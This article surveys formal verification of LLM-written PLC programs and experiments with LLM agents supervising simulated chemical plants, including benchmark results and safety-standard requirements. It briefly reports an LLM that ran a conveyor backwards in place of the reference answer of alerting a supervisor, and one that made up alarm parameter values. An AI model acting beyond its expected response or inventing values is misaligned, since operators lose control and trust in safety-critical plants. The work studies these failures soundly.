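A scan is one cycle of a PLC program. At the start of each scan, the PLC copies all its inputs into memory, so a level reading cannot change halfway through. It then executes the program from top to bottom. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives a typical scan time of 1 to 100 milliseconds. If a program sets an output twice in one scan, only the last value reaches the equipment.

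Suppose an LLM writes this program for the tank's pump:

```
IF level >= 2.9 THEN pump := FALSE; END_IF;
IF start_command THEN pump := TRUE; END_IF;
```

Line 1 stops the pump at a level of 2.9 m or more, and line 2 starts it on command. Each line does what an engineer would expect. The safety property, in the temporal logic that runtime monitors also use, is

G (level ≥ 2.9 → pump off)

Here G ("at all times") means at the end of every scan. A safety property of this kind rules out a bad event, so a finite run is enough to show a violation.

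A model checker is software that searches for such a run. Here it returns a counterexample with a level of 2.95 m and the start command on:

| Point in the scan | Level | Start command | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading the inputs | 2.95 m | On | Off |
| After line 1 | 2.95 m | On | Off |
| After line 2 | 2.95 m | On | On |

The last assignment wins, so the pump runs. The repair is to swap the lines:

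```
IF start_command THEN pump := TRUE; END_IF;
IF level >= 2.9 THEN pump := FALSE; END_IF;
```

Now every scan with a level of 2.9 m or more ends with the pump off, whatever the start command.

LLMs do make this kind of mistake. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, asked GPT-4o for a shift register, in which each of four bits passes its value to the next. The model put the assignments in the wrong order, so a new value spread through all four bits in one scan. The program compiled, and a reset two scans later made its outputs correct again, so anyone who checked only the end of the test would have missed the fault.

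A stairwell-light program that ships with the CONTROLLINO, a commercial controller, has a similar fault. Pressing a button sets a variable to true, but a later instruction in the same scan sets it back to false, so the button can never turn on the light. In *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior describe how their checker found the fault.

### Bounded model checking and k-induction

The tank's fault appears in a single scan, but other faults need a long sequence of inputs. Bounded model checking covers the first k scans. Let Init(s₀) mean that s₀ is a possible starting state, T(s, s′) that one scan can take the program from state s to state s′, and P(s) that the property holds in s. The checker gives a solver the formula

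Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Any solution is a counterexample, complete with the inputs for each scan. If there is no solution, the program is safe for k scans. With a scan time of 10 milliseconds, 100 scans are only one second of operation.

To cover all future scans, k-induction adds an inductive step to the bounded check above, which serves as the base case. The inductive step starts from any k consecutive states that satisfy the property, including states the program can't reach, and shows that the next state must satisfy it too. If both steps succeed, the property holds for every scan. For the repaired tank program, k = 1 is enough because one scan from any state gives the right result.

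The inductive step can fail even when a program is safe. Dantas and colleagues give the example of two counters that count the same pulses and should switch on their outputs together. The solver may start with one counter at 3 and the other at 5, because the inductive step does not check whether the real program can reach that state. The next few pulses will then make the outputs disagree. A larger k does not help, because the counts can stay unequal through any number of scans without a pulse. Engineers have to add an invariant, a fact that is true in every reachable state, such as "the two counts are equal", and prove it as well.

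Other checkers, such as NuSMV, compute the set of reachable states and so need no added invariant. Dantas and colleagues ran NuSMV through PLCverif, a verification platform developed at CERN. NuSMV proved all the safe counter programs in their test. Their own k-induction tool proved none of them, but it found the fault in every faulty version.

### Letting the LLM repair its own code

LLM4PLC, which Fakih and colleagues published in 2024, returns compiler errors and counterexamples to the LLM in a loop:

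1. The LLM writes a program from a description in ordinary language.
2. A grammar checker and a compiler look for errors in the code.
3. A model checker tests the program against formal properties.
4. The LLM receives any errors or counterexamples and revises the program, with guidance from a user.

Zhang and de Sousa (2024) write in *Exploring LLM Support for Generating IEC 61131-3 Graphic Language Programs* that this raised the rate of successful generation from 47% to 72%. They caution that the models may have memorised the test programs, which came from a standard library. Agents4PLC, published later in 2024, divided the work among separate LLM agents for retrieving examples, planning, coding, debugging and validation. It also supplied 117 programming tasks with formal properties.

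*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used those 117 tasks to test a newer system, which adds trial runs of the program to the loop. Averaged over seven language models, 72.6% of the system's programs passed, compared with 63.9% for the best earlier method. But a program needed to satisfy only 80% of its properties to pass, a threshold that Agents4PLC had set. A program with ten properties could therefore pass while violating two of them, including the rule that stops the pump.

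The tasks also contained mistakes. PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks for Tu and colleagues and found that 43 had defects in the standard for judging answers. The team corrected errors such as wrong constants and contradictions. Earlier success rates on this benchmark therefore partly measure agreement with faulty specifications.

Programs did worse when they had to fit into an existing project. On 65 such tasks, SemaPLC scored 52.2 out of 100 for matching the outputs of a reference program, compared with 31.4 for the best earlier method. With one of the models, adding the checks layer by layer raised this score from 23.1 to 54.1. Tu and colleagues, several of whom work for the robot maker KUKA, report that PLC development time fell by 45% on average in internal projects there.

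Chen and colleagues compared the outputs of generated programs with those of reference programs after every scan, on 301 tasks. Across eight LLMs and four generation methods, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% gave the right outputs throughout. For programs written in a single attempt, the share with correct outputs fell from 87% when the reference had at most 20 lines to 49% when it had more than 80. Testing, unlike proof, covers only the chosen input sequences, but this comparison checks every output, including those that no formal property constrains.

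### Control logic for whole plant sections

The largest published test on realistic plant documents is probably *Spec2Control* (2025), by Koziolek, Braun and colleagues at the automation company ABB. Control narratives, the documents in which customers describe how a plant should work, can exceed 500 pages. Spec2Control turns each section of a narrative into a diagram of connected function blocks from a tested library, such as PID controllers and valve drivers. Real narratives are confidential, so the team used an LLM to generate ten for different kinds of plant, with 65 sections in total. Control engineers checked that they were realistic.

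GPT-5 chose the right control strategy in every section and made 98.6% of the strategy's connections correctly. It also set 168 of 173 alarm parameters correctly. For the other five, it made up a value or left out one that the narrative specified. A 3% error rate is low for a first draft but high for alarms, and a large plant has thousands of them.

The connection score also excludes glue logic (the Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic between the main blocks). Engineers can write this logic in many valid ways, so a direct comparison with the reference diagrams would have been misleading. But interlocks are often built from glue logic, so the score does not show how many interlocks were correct.

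Koziolek and colleagues estimate that the system saves 94–96% of the labour, but this leaves out the time to check that each diagram does what the narrative requires. They estimate that checking takes a median of 42.8 minutes per section and assume that building a diagram by hand takes two to three times as long. If checking time is added for both system-built and hand-built diagrams, the saving falls to roughly 63–72%, which is still large. All these times are estimates.

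Spec2Control does not include formal verification, and lists the lack of verification, for example by simulation, as a threat to the study's validity. It relies on the tested blocks, the limited ways of combining them, and the simulation and acceptance tests that plants already require. Model checking could be added between generation and those tests, and the interlocks would be an obvious place to start.

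### Checking the verifier

A model checker usually cannot read a PLC program directly, so other software first translates the program into the checker's own language. A mistake in the translation can make the proof worthless. Dantas and colleagues have studied this problem in their own family of tools for verifying ladder diagrams, a graphical PLC language that resembles relay circuits.

In July 2026, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior compared an earlier version of their verifier with an independent interpreter that executes the diagrams scan by scan. They report in *K-ESBMC* (2026) that the two agreed on 10 of 13 programs. The verifier got the other three wrong because it mishandled timers. In two versions of a traffic-light program, it let the timers take any value and reported an impossible collision between green phases.

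The third error was more dangerous. In the stairwell program, a timer keeps the light on after a person has left. The property required the light to be off unless the motion sensor or the button was active, so the program violated it. The verifier left the timer out of its model, printed a warning that it had done so, and reported that the program was safe.

The October version, ESBMC-PLC, finds this violation. It also refuses almost all programs that contain instructions it cannot translate exactly. On 241 ladder-diagram test programs, the results were:

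| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Proved safe | 127 |
| Violation correctly found | 90 |
| Refused | 17 |
| Reported safe, but an arithmetic overflow was possible | 7 |

The median run took 0.03 seconds. No verdict contradicted the expected answer, although the team had corrected one expected answer after an earlier run of the tool. The team wrote 217 of the 241 programs, so the results are weak evidence about industrial code.

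The evidence that the translation is correct is stronger. Dantas and colleagues prove on paper that, under stated assumptions, one pass through the translated program matches one scan of the diagram. For each program, they also use a solver to check whether any input and stored state could make the translation behave differently from the code generated by MATIEC, an open-source PLC compiler. They then repeat the check with one output reversed to confirm that it can detect a difference.

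The translations matched for 210 of 229 programs, and all 13 differences came from the handling of custom function blocks. The team found another 413 programs on GitHub, written by other people. ESBMC-PLC accepted only 115 of these, mostly very small, and all 104 the team could check matched. PLCverif with NuSMV, which uses neither the new translation nor the same checker, gave the same verdict on all 207 test programs it could run.

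### Checking a plan step by step

The same methods work for plans. Suppose an LLM proposes to restart the tank by starting the pump and then opening the outlet valve, but engineers require the outlet to be open first. In temporal logic, the rule is

(pump off) U (outlet open)

where U means "until". Software converts the rule into a small state machine with three states: waiting, satisfied and violated. It begins in "waiting" and reads the plan one step at a time. Starting the pump moves it to "violated", so the software rejects the plan and returns the step and the rule to the LLM. If the LLM reverses the steps, opening the outlet moves the state machine to "satisfied", and the plan passes.

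This checks the order of the steps but assumes each one works. If the outlet valve sticks, the approved plan will still start the pump. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) similarly criticizes checks on finished plans for covering one sequence of events instead of the logic of the task. A better plan would start the pump only after a position switch confirms the valve is open. The checker can then let the switch input take any value and confirm that the pump stays off unless the switch shows the valve is open.

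*Soteria* (2026) combines verified planning with enforcement while the agent runs, which could also catch departures from the plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found weaknesses at every stage: the formal specification may have the wrong meaning, the model may be inaccurate, and blocking single unsafe actions may not make the whole task safe.

### Properties that nobody wrote down

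The repaired tank program satisfies its property, but so would a program that never starts the pump. Engineers also need properties that specify what the program must do, such as start the pump on command when the level is low. Similarly, the traffic-light program satisfies its safety property, that the two green phases never overlap, partly because it gets stuck in the north–south phase and never gives the other direction a green light.

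Dantas and colleagues measured how much behaviour a typical set of properties covers. They made small changes to two test programs, such as reversing a contact or removing a condition, and 40 of the changes altered the programs' behaviour. The properties supplied with the programs caught 11 of the 40 (27%). In programs the team wrote to exercise particular instructions, the properties caught 32 of 73 (44%). Engineers can use the same method on their own programs to find behaviour that no property covers.

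### Specifications that are wrong or trivially true

An LLM can also write the formal properties, but it may then prove the wrong thing. Asked to stop the pump when the tank is nearly full, it might write

G (level ≥ 2.9 → F pump off)

F sets no deadline, so a program that stops the pump an hour later would satisfy this, long after the tank had overflowed.

A property can also be trivially true because its condition never occurs. This happens if the LLM writes the limit as 290, in centimetres, while the program measures the level in metres. A checker that is given the sensor's maximum reading of 4 m will then approve any program, including the faulty one with the lines in the wrong order. ESBMC-PLC guards against this by checking separately whether each condition can occur. Of 207 properties it checked this way, two were trivially true. One of them revealed a program that should alternate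 between two pumps but never runs the second.

*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic* checks LLM-written specifications against a fixed set of safety constraints. Its software tests for inclusion, meaning that every sequence of events the specification allows must also satisfy the constraints. The paper reports no violations after correction. But a specification that contradicts itself allows no sequences and would pass any inclusion test, so engineers also need to check that it allows some useful behaviour.

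The risk is similar when software also builds the controller. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) start from a plain-language description of a task, which is to reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. An LLM translates the description into a formal specification, and the system then constructs a controller to meet it. If the LLM entered a tank's limit as 3.5 m instead of 3.0 m, the controller could meet the specification and still exceed the tank's real limit.

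Even a specification written by a person can be wrong. The stairwell property required the light to go off as soon as the person left, but the timer was meant to keep it on. Dantas and colleagues suggest asking instead how long the light can stay on after the last movement. A person therefore has to decide whether a counterexample shows a fault in the program or in the property. An LLM told only to remove the violation might remove the timer and leave the faulty property in place.

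### The missing tank

The proof for the repaired program covers only the command to the pump, not the water level in the tank. With the 30-second pump delay from the earlier fallback example, the tank still overflows even though the property holds in every scan.

Adding the property "level ≤ 3.0" would not solve this, because the level is an input and the checker allows inputs to take any value. It would immediately return a counterexample with a level of 3.1 m. To prove anything about the water, engineers have to add a model of the tank, the pump and its delay. The proof then depends on that model, just as a simulation gate depends on its digital twin. *PLCWorld* (2026) instead tests LLM-written programs in simulations where the programs' outputs change the plant, which in turn changes their inputs.

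### When there are too many states

Proofs become harder as programs store more information, because the number of possible states grows rapidly, a problem called state explosion. Eight timers that each hold a 16-bit number have 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible combinations of values. In *ESBMC-PLC+*, from June 2026, Dantas and colleagues report that the checker nuXmv timed out after 120 seconds on some timer programs. But in their October comparison, PLCverif with NuSMV took at most two seconds per program, including those with timers, so the difficulty probably depends heavily on how the translator represents timers.

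Long delays are a problem for bounded checking too. ESBMC-PLC took 32 seconds to check a two-second deadline over 201 scans of fixed length. When each scan could last between 10 and 30 milliseconds, it covered only nine scans in 300 seconds. With extra invariants about the timer, k-induction proved deadlines for timers of up to 20 seconds in less than 0.2 seconds, but only for programs in which a single timer determines the response.

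### When the controller runs something else

A program that has been proved correct can also fail on the hardware that runs it. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives the example of a tank alarm that should sound at 80% full. The sensor gives a number from 0 to 1,023, which the program converts to a percentage by multiplying by 100 and dividing by 1,023. When the checker assumes 32-bit integers, it proves that the alarm always works. But many small controllers use 16-bit integers, which cannot exceed 32,767. At a reading of 898, or 88% full, the product should be 89,800, but it wraps around to 24,264. The program then calculates a level of 23% and doesn't sound the alarm.

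The checker therefore needs the controller's word length, and also the sensor's range. When Dantas and colleagues checked 123 real programs for 16-bit overflow without limiting the inputs, 54 produced false alarms, some based on readings as low as −32,764. Limiting the inputs to 0–1,023 removed all 54 false alarms, but the checker still could not prove those programs safe. It proved 32 programs safe and left 91 undecided. None of the real programs turned out to have the overflow fault, so it may be rare. The team did not run the programs on physical controllers.

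Actual timing can also differ from the timing assumed in a proof. In one ESBMC-PLC test, the checker proved that a program would respond within 50 milliseconds if every scan took 10 milliseconds, but a single 40-millisecond scan raised the actual response time to 80 milliseconds.

The simplest way for the running program to differ from the verified one is an edit after verification. SemaPLC discards all earlier results after any change to the program and compares the delivered file's digital fingerprint with that of the version that last compiled. A plant could extend this to the file that engineers load into the PLC, so that a late change to one line, such as moving the start command back below the level check, would require a new proof.

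## Testing on faults the system has not seen

A formal proof covers only the properties that engineers wrote down, and a digital twin covers only the faults that they modelled. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their own system cannot simulate a truly novel fault until someone has described it. Only experiments can show how an LLM-supervised plant copes with such a fault. Researchers have now run hundreds of simulated upsets with LLMs in charge, but in most of them the fault was already in the system's rules, prompts or simulator.

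### Twenty fault scenarios in one plant

The broadest comparison of gates is *OperAItor*, which Vyas and Mercangöz published in November 2026. Their simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. A heated reactor converts 70% of the feed, a vent removes the hydrogen, and a ten-tray distillation column produces about 4 tonnes of acetone an hour. Eight control loops run the plant, and five of its pumps have a standby. Eleven interlocks act as the SIS, six of which stop the whole plant. The chemistry is partly invented, as industry runs this reaction in the gas phase at much higher temperatures.

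The 20 scenarios use ten kinds of fault, such as failed pumps, a leaking drum, a stuck heater and a pressure sensor that reads too low. Ten scenarios have one fault, seven have two, and three have three. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop.

Vyas and Mercangöz set the length of each fault by first running the scenario with a permanent fault and no agent. If the plant stopped, they usually set the fault to end ten minutes after that point. A real fault lasts until someone repairs it, but an agent succeeds in this test if it keeps the plant running a little longer than it would have run without an agent, and doesn't cause a later stop.

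Four LLMs each ran with five kinds of validation. The weakest checked only that a command was valid and within range. Each of the other four added to this check, using either a second call to the same LLM as judge, a digital twin, the ADMIT gates for evidence, authority and procedure (T0–T3), or those gates plus a simulation (T0–T4). GPT-5 nano also ran under an earlier scheme in which it could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the later, event-driven scheme, an LLM made one decision per fault unless a new top-priority alarm or pump failure triggered another.

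The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios, with the average time per decision in brackets.

| Model | No validation | LLM judge | Digital twin | ADMIT T0–T3 | ADMIT T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 (21 s) | 11 (29 s) | 5 (167 s) | 5 (42 s) | 6 (143 s) |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 (8 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (118 s) | 5 (28 s) | 7 (99 s) |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 (66 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (336 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (398 s) |
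| Mistral 7B | 7 (76 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (405 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (361 s) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 (138 s) | 15 (164 s) | 12 (109 s) | 7 (90 s) | 9 (191 s) |

In the event-driven scheme, the first three models had 5 to 8 stops regardless of the validation used. Seven stops was a common result, probably because most configurations failed in seven scenarios, four with a loss of condenser cooling and three with a leaking drum. The larger models seem to have handled the other 11 scenarios without a gate, which left little for the gates to improve.

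Validation made more difference when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes. The digital twin and the T0–T3 gates each cut the stops from 9 to 5. Repeated decisions gave the model more chances to do harm, but the two decision schemes also differed in how they diagnosed faults and reported rejections, so the frequency of decisions may not fully explain the difference.

Llama, the smallest model, improved the most, but blocking dangerous actions may explain little of that improvement. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing without validation. With the T0–T3 gates, it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. These four cases probably account for most of the fall from 13 stops to 7. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured form the gates require and the messages they return guided the model towards a usable command. The LLM judge had no such structure and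 raised the number of stops to 15.

Each cell in the table comes from one run per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be luck. The financial results add little. The best configuration recovered $265,000 of a $399,000 loss, but $360,000 of that loss came from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop.

The 100 event-driven runs with GPT-5 nano cost only $1.58 in total, although the heaviest validation, T0–T4, used 8.0 million tokens, compared with 0.9 million without validation. Delay is a more serious problem. Qwen3 with the T0–T4 gates averaged 398 seconds (about 6.6 minutes) per decision on the team's graphics processor, and the quickest of the pump failures stops the plant in about seven minutes. In a separate test, the monitoring software took up to two minutes to confirm this fault. The simulation paused for each decision; without that pause, the standby pump would probably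 have started too late.

### When no single action is enough

The condenser turns vapour from the top of the column back into liquid, which collects in a drum. In four of the scenarios its effectiveness falls to 0.2. The heat it can remove is proportional to

u × η × (vapour temperature − water temperature)

where u is the opening of the cooling-water valve and η is the effectiveness. The valve is normally about 60% open, so opening it fully raises u from 0.6 to 1.0. If η was 1 before the fault and the temperatures stay the same, the condenser can then remove only a third of its normal heat (0.2 compared with 0.6). The drum runs low, and an interlock stops the plant about 13 minutes after the fault begins.

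Vyas and Mercangöz simulated each available action separately to see whether any would keep the plant within its limits. The actions included starting standby pumps, changing throughput, releasing gas, using the reactor's emergency cooling and changing the temperature setpoints at either end of the column. None worked, though the search did not cover combinations, such as reducing feed and steam together. When no available action can keep a plant within its limits, a better language model or gate cannot find one, so the right response may be a call for help or a controlled shutdown.

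More information did not reliably help with choosing the action either. In a small follow-up on six failed scenarios, Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini extra material, including an operating manual and descriptions of the process. The versions with plant knowledge from a graph avoided a stop in between 0 and 4 of 12 runs, and none of the 8 runs without it did. In several trials, both models kept proposing to send more liquid back to the column while the drum was draining.

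### Faults that were already in the catalogue

None of the 20 scenarios was unseen in the sense used here. The plant's knowledge graph listed 16 kinds of fault with their symptoms and linked equipment to possible actions. The diagnosis software could choose only from a catalogue of named faults. The ADMIT profile even contained all 20 benchmark cases.

The digital twin had the most complete information because it was an exact copy of the faulty plant, though that information did not include when a fault would end. Its results are therefore an upper limit on what a twin could do here. If a real fault occurred that nobody had modelled, the twin would predict the behaviour of a healthy plant.

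The fault detector can raise an alarm about a fault that is missing from the catalogue. Vyas and Mercangöz fitted it to 3,040 samples of normal operation, including ordinary disturbances, and it reports any large departure from them. The diagnosis software would then have to mislabel the fault as one from the catalogue.

### Thirteen disturbances in a chemical plant

Alhazmi separated development from testing more carefully, developing the prompt on a different set of pilot scenarios and fixing the severity of each test disturbance before running any LLM. The 13 test scenarios on the Tennessee Eastman process fall into three groups that require different responses. In five, the basic control loops can cope and the LLM should do nothing. In another five, the reactor reaches its pressure limit without intervention. The last three require a change of product grade that the basic loops cannot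 make alone. Alhazmi ran each scenario three times with different measurement noise.

| Supervisor | Shutdowns (of 39) | Needless interventions (of 15) | Correct final diagnoses (of 39) | Mean production (m³) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loops only | 15 | 0 | – | 754 | – |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 | – |
| Nine-rule script | 0 | 4 | 3 | 961 | – |
| Sonnet-5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 26 | 999 | $2.32 |
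| Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 27 | 987 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 | $0.07 |

In the runs where pressure was the danger, Sonnet-5 at high effort kept the average peak pressure slightly lower than conventional control (2,774 kPa compared with 2,797 kPa), partly by feeding in about 19% less material.

The gate in these tests ran a six-hour simulation of most proposals but rarely intervened. It rejected 3 proposals in 468 decisions by Sonnet-5 at high effort, and when Alhazmi switched it off, all 39 runs still finished. Alhazmi's simulation mainly tested whether an action would bring a shutdown closer or reduce a thin safety margin. *OperAItor*'s twin required a full recovery, and it rejected almost every first proposal from GPT-5 nano in the repeated-decision scheme. A rejection rate therefore depends heavily on the gate's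 acceptance criteria and is a poor measure of how much danger the gate removes.

All three shutdowns involved the level in the same vessel and happened between 11.6 and 22 hours into the run. In one of them, GLM-5.2 correctly diagnosed a change in feed composition and switched on the right control loops. About half an hour later it wrongly diagnosed a lost feed, and its next setpoint changes overfilled the vessel. Each action that reached the plant had passed the gate, which ran a six-hour simulation of one action at a time.

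The LLMs had much more information than they would have about a new fault. They chose each diagnosis from a closed list of 12, and their actions included switching on control loops that engineers had already designed for this plant. The simulation they could query included the active disturbance. The Tennessee Eastman process dates from 1993 and has a large literature, so the models' training data probably covered its standard disturbances.

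A pilot tested what happens without this help, but on only four scenarios. When the simulation had no information about the disturbance, the share of the run that DeepSeek handled without passing control to an operator fell from 100% to 84.5%. Adding a stricter gate against needless action lowered it to 39.5%. Passing control to an operator may be the right choice in an unfamiliar situation, but the operator then has to be ready to take over.

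Alhazmi also generated 64 wider scenarios with varying faults, severities and production targets, but did not run the LLMs on them. Judged only by shutdowns, the nine-rule script did best, keeping the plant running in 191 of 192 runs compared with 189 for full conventional control. But it broke operating constraints about 11 times as often and intervened needlessly in 78 of 135 runs.

### Events outside the written procedure

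The tests in Xia's thesis come closer to testing unseen events, at least for models without extra training. They first appeared in a paper by Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024), *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*. They used a laboratory production system with conveyors, sensors and a robot arm. The LLM's prompt described the equipment, listed the available commands and set out a standard operating procedure.

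To create each test case, a person operated the system by hand while software recorded the events and commands. The LLM later received the events and had to return the same command. Of the 100 cases, 68 followed the written procedure and 32 did not, for example because a part was missing or a sensor had failed. In one case, a conveyor did not move forward. The reference answer was to alert a supervisor, but the LLM ran the conveyor backwards for two seconds to clear a possible jam.

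The team then trained the models further on examples of events and correct commands. The table shows the share of commands that matched the reference.

| Model | Routine events | Unexpected events | Unexpected events after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 50% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 3% | 91% |
| Qwen2 72B | 85% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2 7B | 63% | 69% | 97% |
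| Mixtral 8x7B | 34% | 19% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 63% | Unusable output |

GPT-4o made no mistakes on routine events but got only 13 of the 32 unexpected ones right. Testing it only on the procedure would not have revealed this. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been acceptable alternatives, since raters gave its reasons on the unexpected events an average of 4.0 out of 5. The models tested date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

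The scores after training do not measure performance on unexpected events, because Xia and colleagues trained the models on the same 100 cases they used for testing. GPT-4o's perfect score shows that it learned those answers. They tested this way because the machine mostly repeats the same tasks and they wanted to find out whether a model could learn them. The thesis leaves out Qwen2 72B, which got worse after a form of training that needs less compute, and Mistral 7B, so its summary of the gains looks more consistent than the original results.

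### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system handles every test case correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

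| Clean independent tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Fifty clean tests are therefore compatible with a system that fails in one emergency out of 17. Even the least strict end of the SIL 2 band is a failure rate of 1%. Lower confidence requires fewer tests, and *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the example of 45 clean runs to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

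Small tests also often miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that produces harmful output 0.1% of the time has a 73% chance of producing none in a test of 313 prompts. The paper still recommends publishing the upper bound on the failure rate, because even a modest bound is more informative than "no failures found".

If one test fails, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 473 tests instead of 299. Estimating the rate takes more tests than showing that it is below a limit. Engineers need about 770 randomly chosen cases to estimate a true rate of 0.5% to within 0.5 percentage points, according to the formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026).

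### Why the runs are not independent

All these figures assume that every test has the same chance of failure and that the results are independent of one another. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) calls equal probability a simple approach. It suits plant faults badly, though it may suit identical parts from one production line.

Success with one fault does not establish that a system can handle another. In reactor tests by Vyas and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in all ten runs with a degraded pump but failed in six of ten with a stuck cooling valve. Even 300 successful runs with the degraded pump would not have revealed the failures with the valve.

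The choice of what to count can change the upper bound on the shutdown rate considerably. Sonnet-5 at high effort had no shutdowns in 39 of Alhazmi's runs, which would give a bound of 7.4% if the runs were independent. But the runs were 13 scenarios, each repeated with three sets of measurement noise, and counting scenarios instead of runs gives a bound of 21%. Only five of the scenarios threatened a shutdown without intervention, and counting only those gives a bound of 45%.

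*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an AI evaluation method on 20 components and found no false alarms, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Splitting the same components into 54 smaller units would have lowered the limit to 5.4%, but the paper follows the stricter practice of basing its safety verdict on the 20 components. It also states that the limit does not apply to kinds of component absent from the test.

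Even 13 separate scenarios are not a random sample of future faults. Alhazmi adjusted each one to show a particular behaviour, and Vyas and Mercangöz chose combinations to stress different parts of their plant. This is a sensible way to compare supervisors, but nobody knows how often such faults occur in practice, so 7 stops in 20 scenarios does not mean that an agent would fail in 35% of real emergencies. The true figure could be lower, because the scenarios are severe, or higher, because they include only faults the designers thought of.

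*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) separates these risks with a formula:

P(failure) = P(failure | inside)·P(inside) + P(failure | outside)·P(outside)

Suppose tests show that a system fails in at most 1% of emergencies within the scope for which engineers designed and tested it, but 2% of emergencies fall outside that scope. If the system might fail in all of those, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.02, or about 3%. Further testing inside the scope cannot bring this upper bound below 2%. Engineers would have to widen the scope, or add a way to detect situations outside it and hand control to something else.

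If tests come from a random sample, they can also help estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. A standard rule, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If four kinds of failure occur once each in 200 random emergencies, the estimated chance is about 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses this idea to derive an upper bound that engineers can update after every test, stopping once it is low enough. The basic method assumes that all cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Wear, new equipment or a change of raw material could break that assumption at a plant.

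### How to test with unseen faults

A fair test would remove all information about a fault from the system and then inject that fault into the plant. In *OperAItor*, engineers could delete the restricted hydrogen vent from the fault catalogue, the knowledge graph and the ADMIT profile, then model a normal vent in the twin and a restricted one in the simulated plant. The diagnosis software would also need to be able to report an unknown fault. Bahi and Masrur ran a similar test by retraining their error detector with one type of error left out each time, and its score on slow drifts collapsed.

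Withholding one known fault at a time is an easier test than a new fault, because the designers built the rest of the system with the known fault in mind. It would help if a separate team chose the test faults from incident records at other plants, randomized their timing and severity, and kept them from the designers. Once the designers have used a failure to improve a prompt or a rule, the next test needs new cases. Alhazmi's classifier, a conventional program that names faults, shows the value of keeping test cases separate from development cases. It learned from 48 scenarios, then correctly named the fault in only 52% of cases from 16 others. The plant still kept running in all 16, because the override loops worked even when the diagnosis was wrong.

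Scoring should count a prompt call for help as a success when no action can save production, as may be true of the cooling-loss cases. The main *OperAItor* runs measured plant stops and financial results, neither of which rewards a call for help. Alhazmi recorded orderly shutdowns as safe but unproductive, although no LLM ordered one. Tests should also let the plant keep running while the LLM decides, and compare the LLM with doing nothing, a simple script and full conventional control.

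The computing for a large test would be affordable. At the rates in these studies, 3,000 runs would cost about $50 with GPT-5 nano or $7,000 with Sonnet-5 at high effort. The difficulty is finding 3,000 realistic faults that differ from one another and from everything the designers have already considered.

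## Safety standards, official guidance and human approval

Passing thousands of tests on realistic faults would not by itself qualify an LLM to operate a safety trip, because the standards also set conditions on how engineers develop a protective function, how separate it is from the rest of the plant, and how anyone may change it.

### What a safety function has to satisfy

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, which adapts it to process plants. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) requires plants to keep the safety instrumented system (SIS) independent enough that the ordinary control system cannot compromise it. If the tank's LLM and its high-level trip share a level sensor that reads 0.2 m too low, the LLM will propose too much water, and the trip at 3.0 m will not act until the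 true level is 3.2 m. The first edition allows a shared device like this only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. IEC (2026) lists the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, as current, and the consultancy Kenexis describes similar independence requirements in it.

Valves wear out at random, and maintenance records give their failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a design mistake, such as the wrong line order in the two-line pump program, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Failure records are a poor guide to such mistakes, so IEC 61508 also includes a rating of how rigorously engineers developed the function. This rating, called systematic capability, runs from SC 1 to SC 4 and depends on work such as writing a precise specification, reviewing the design against it and tracing each test to a requirement. An LLM has no specification of when to close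 a valve, and nobody can review its billions of parameters one by one.

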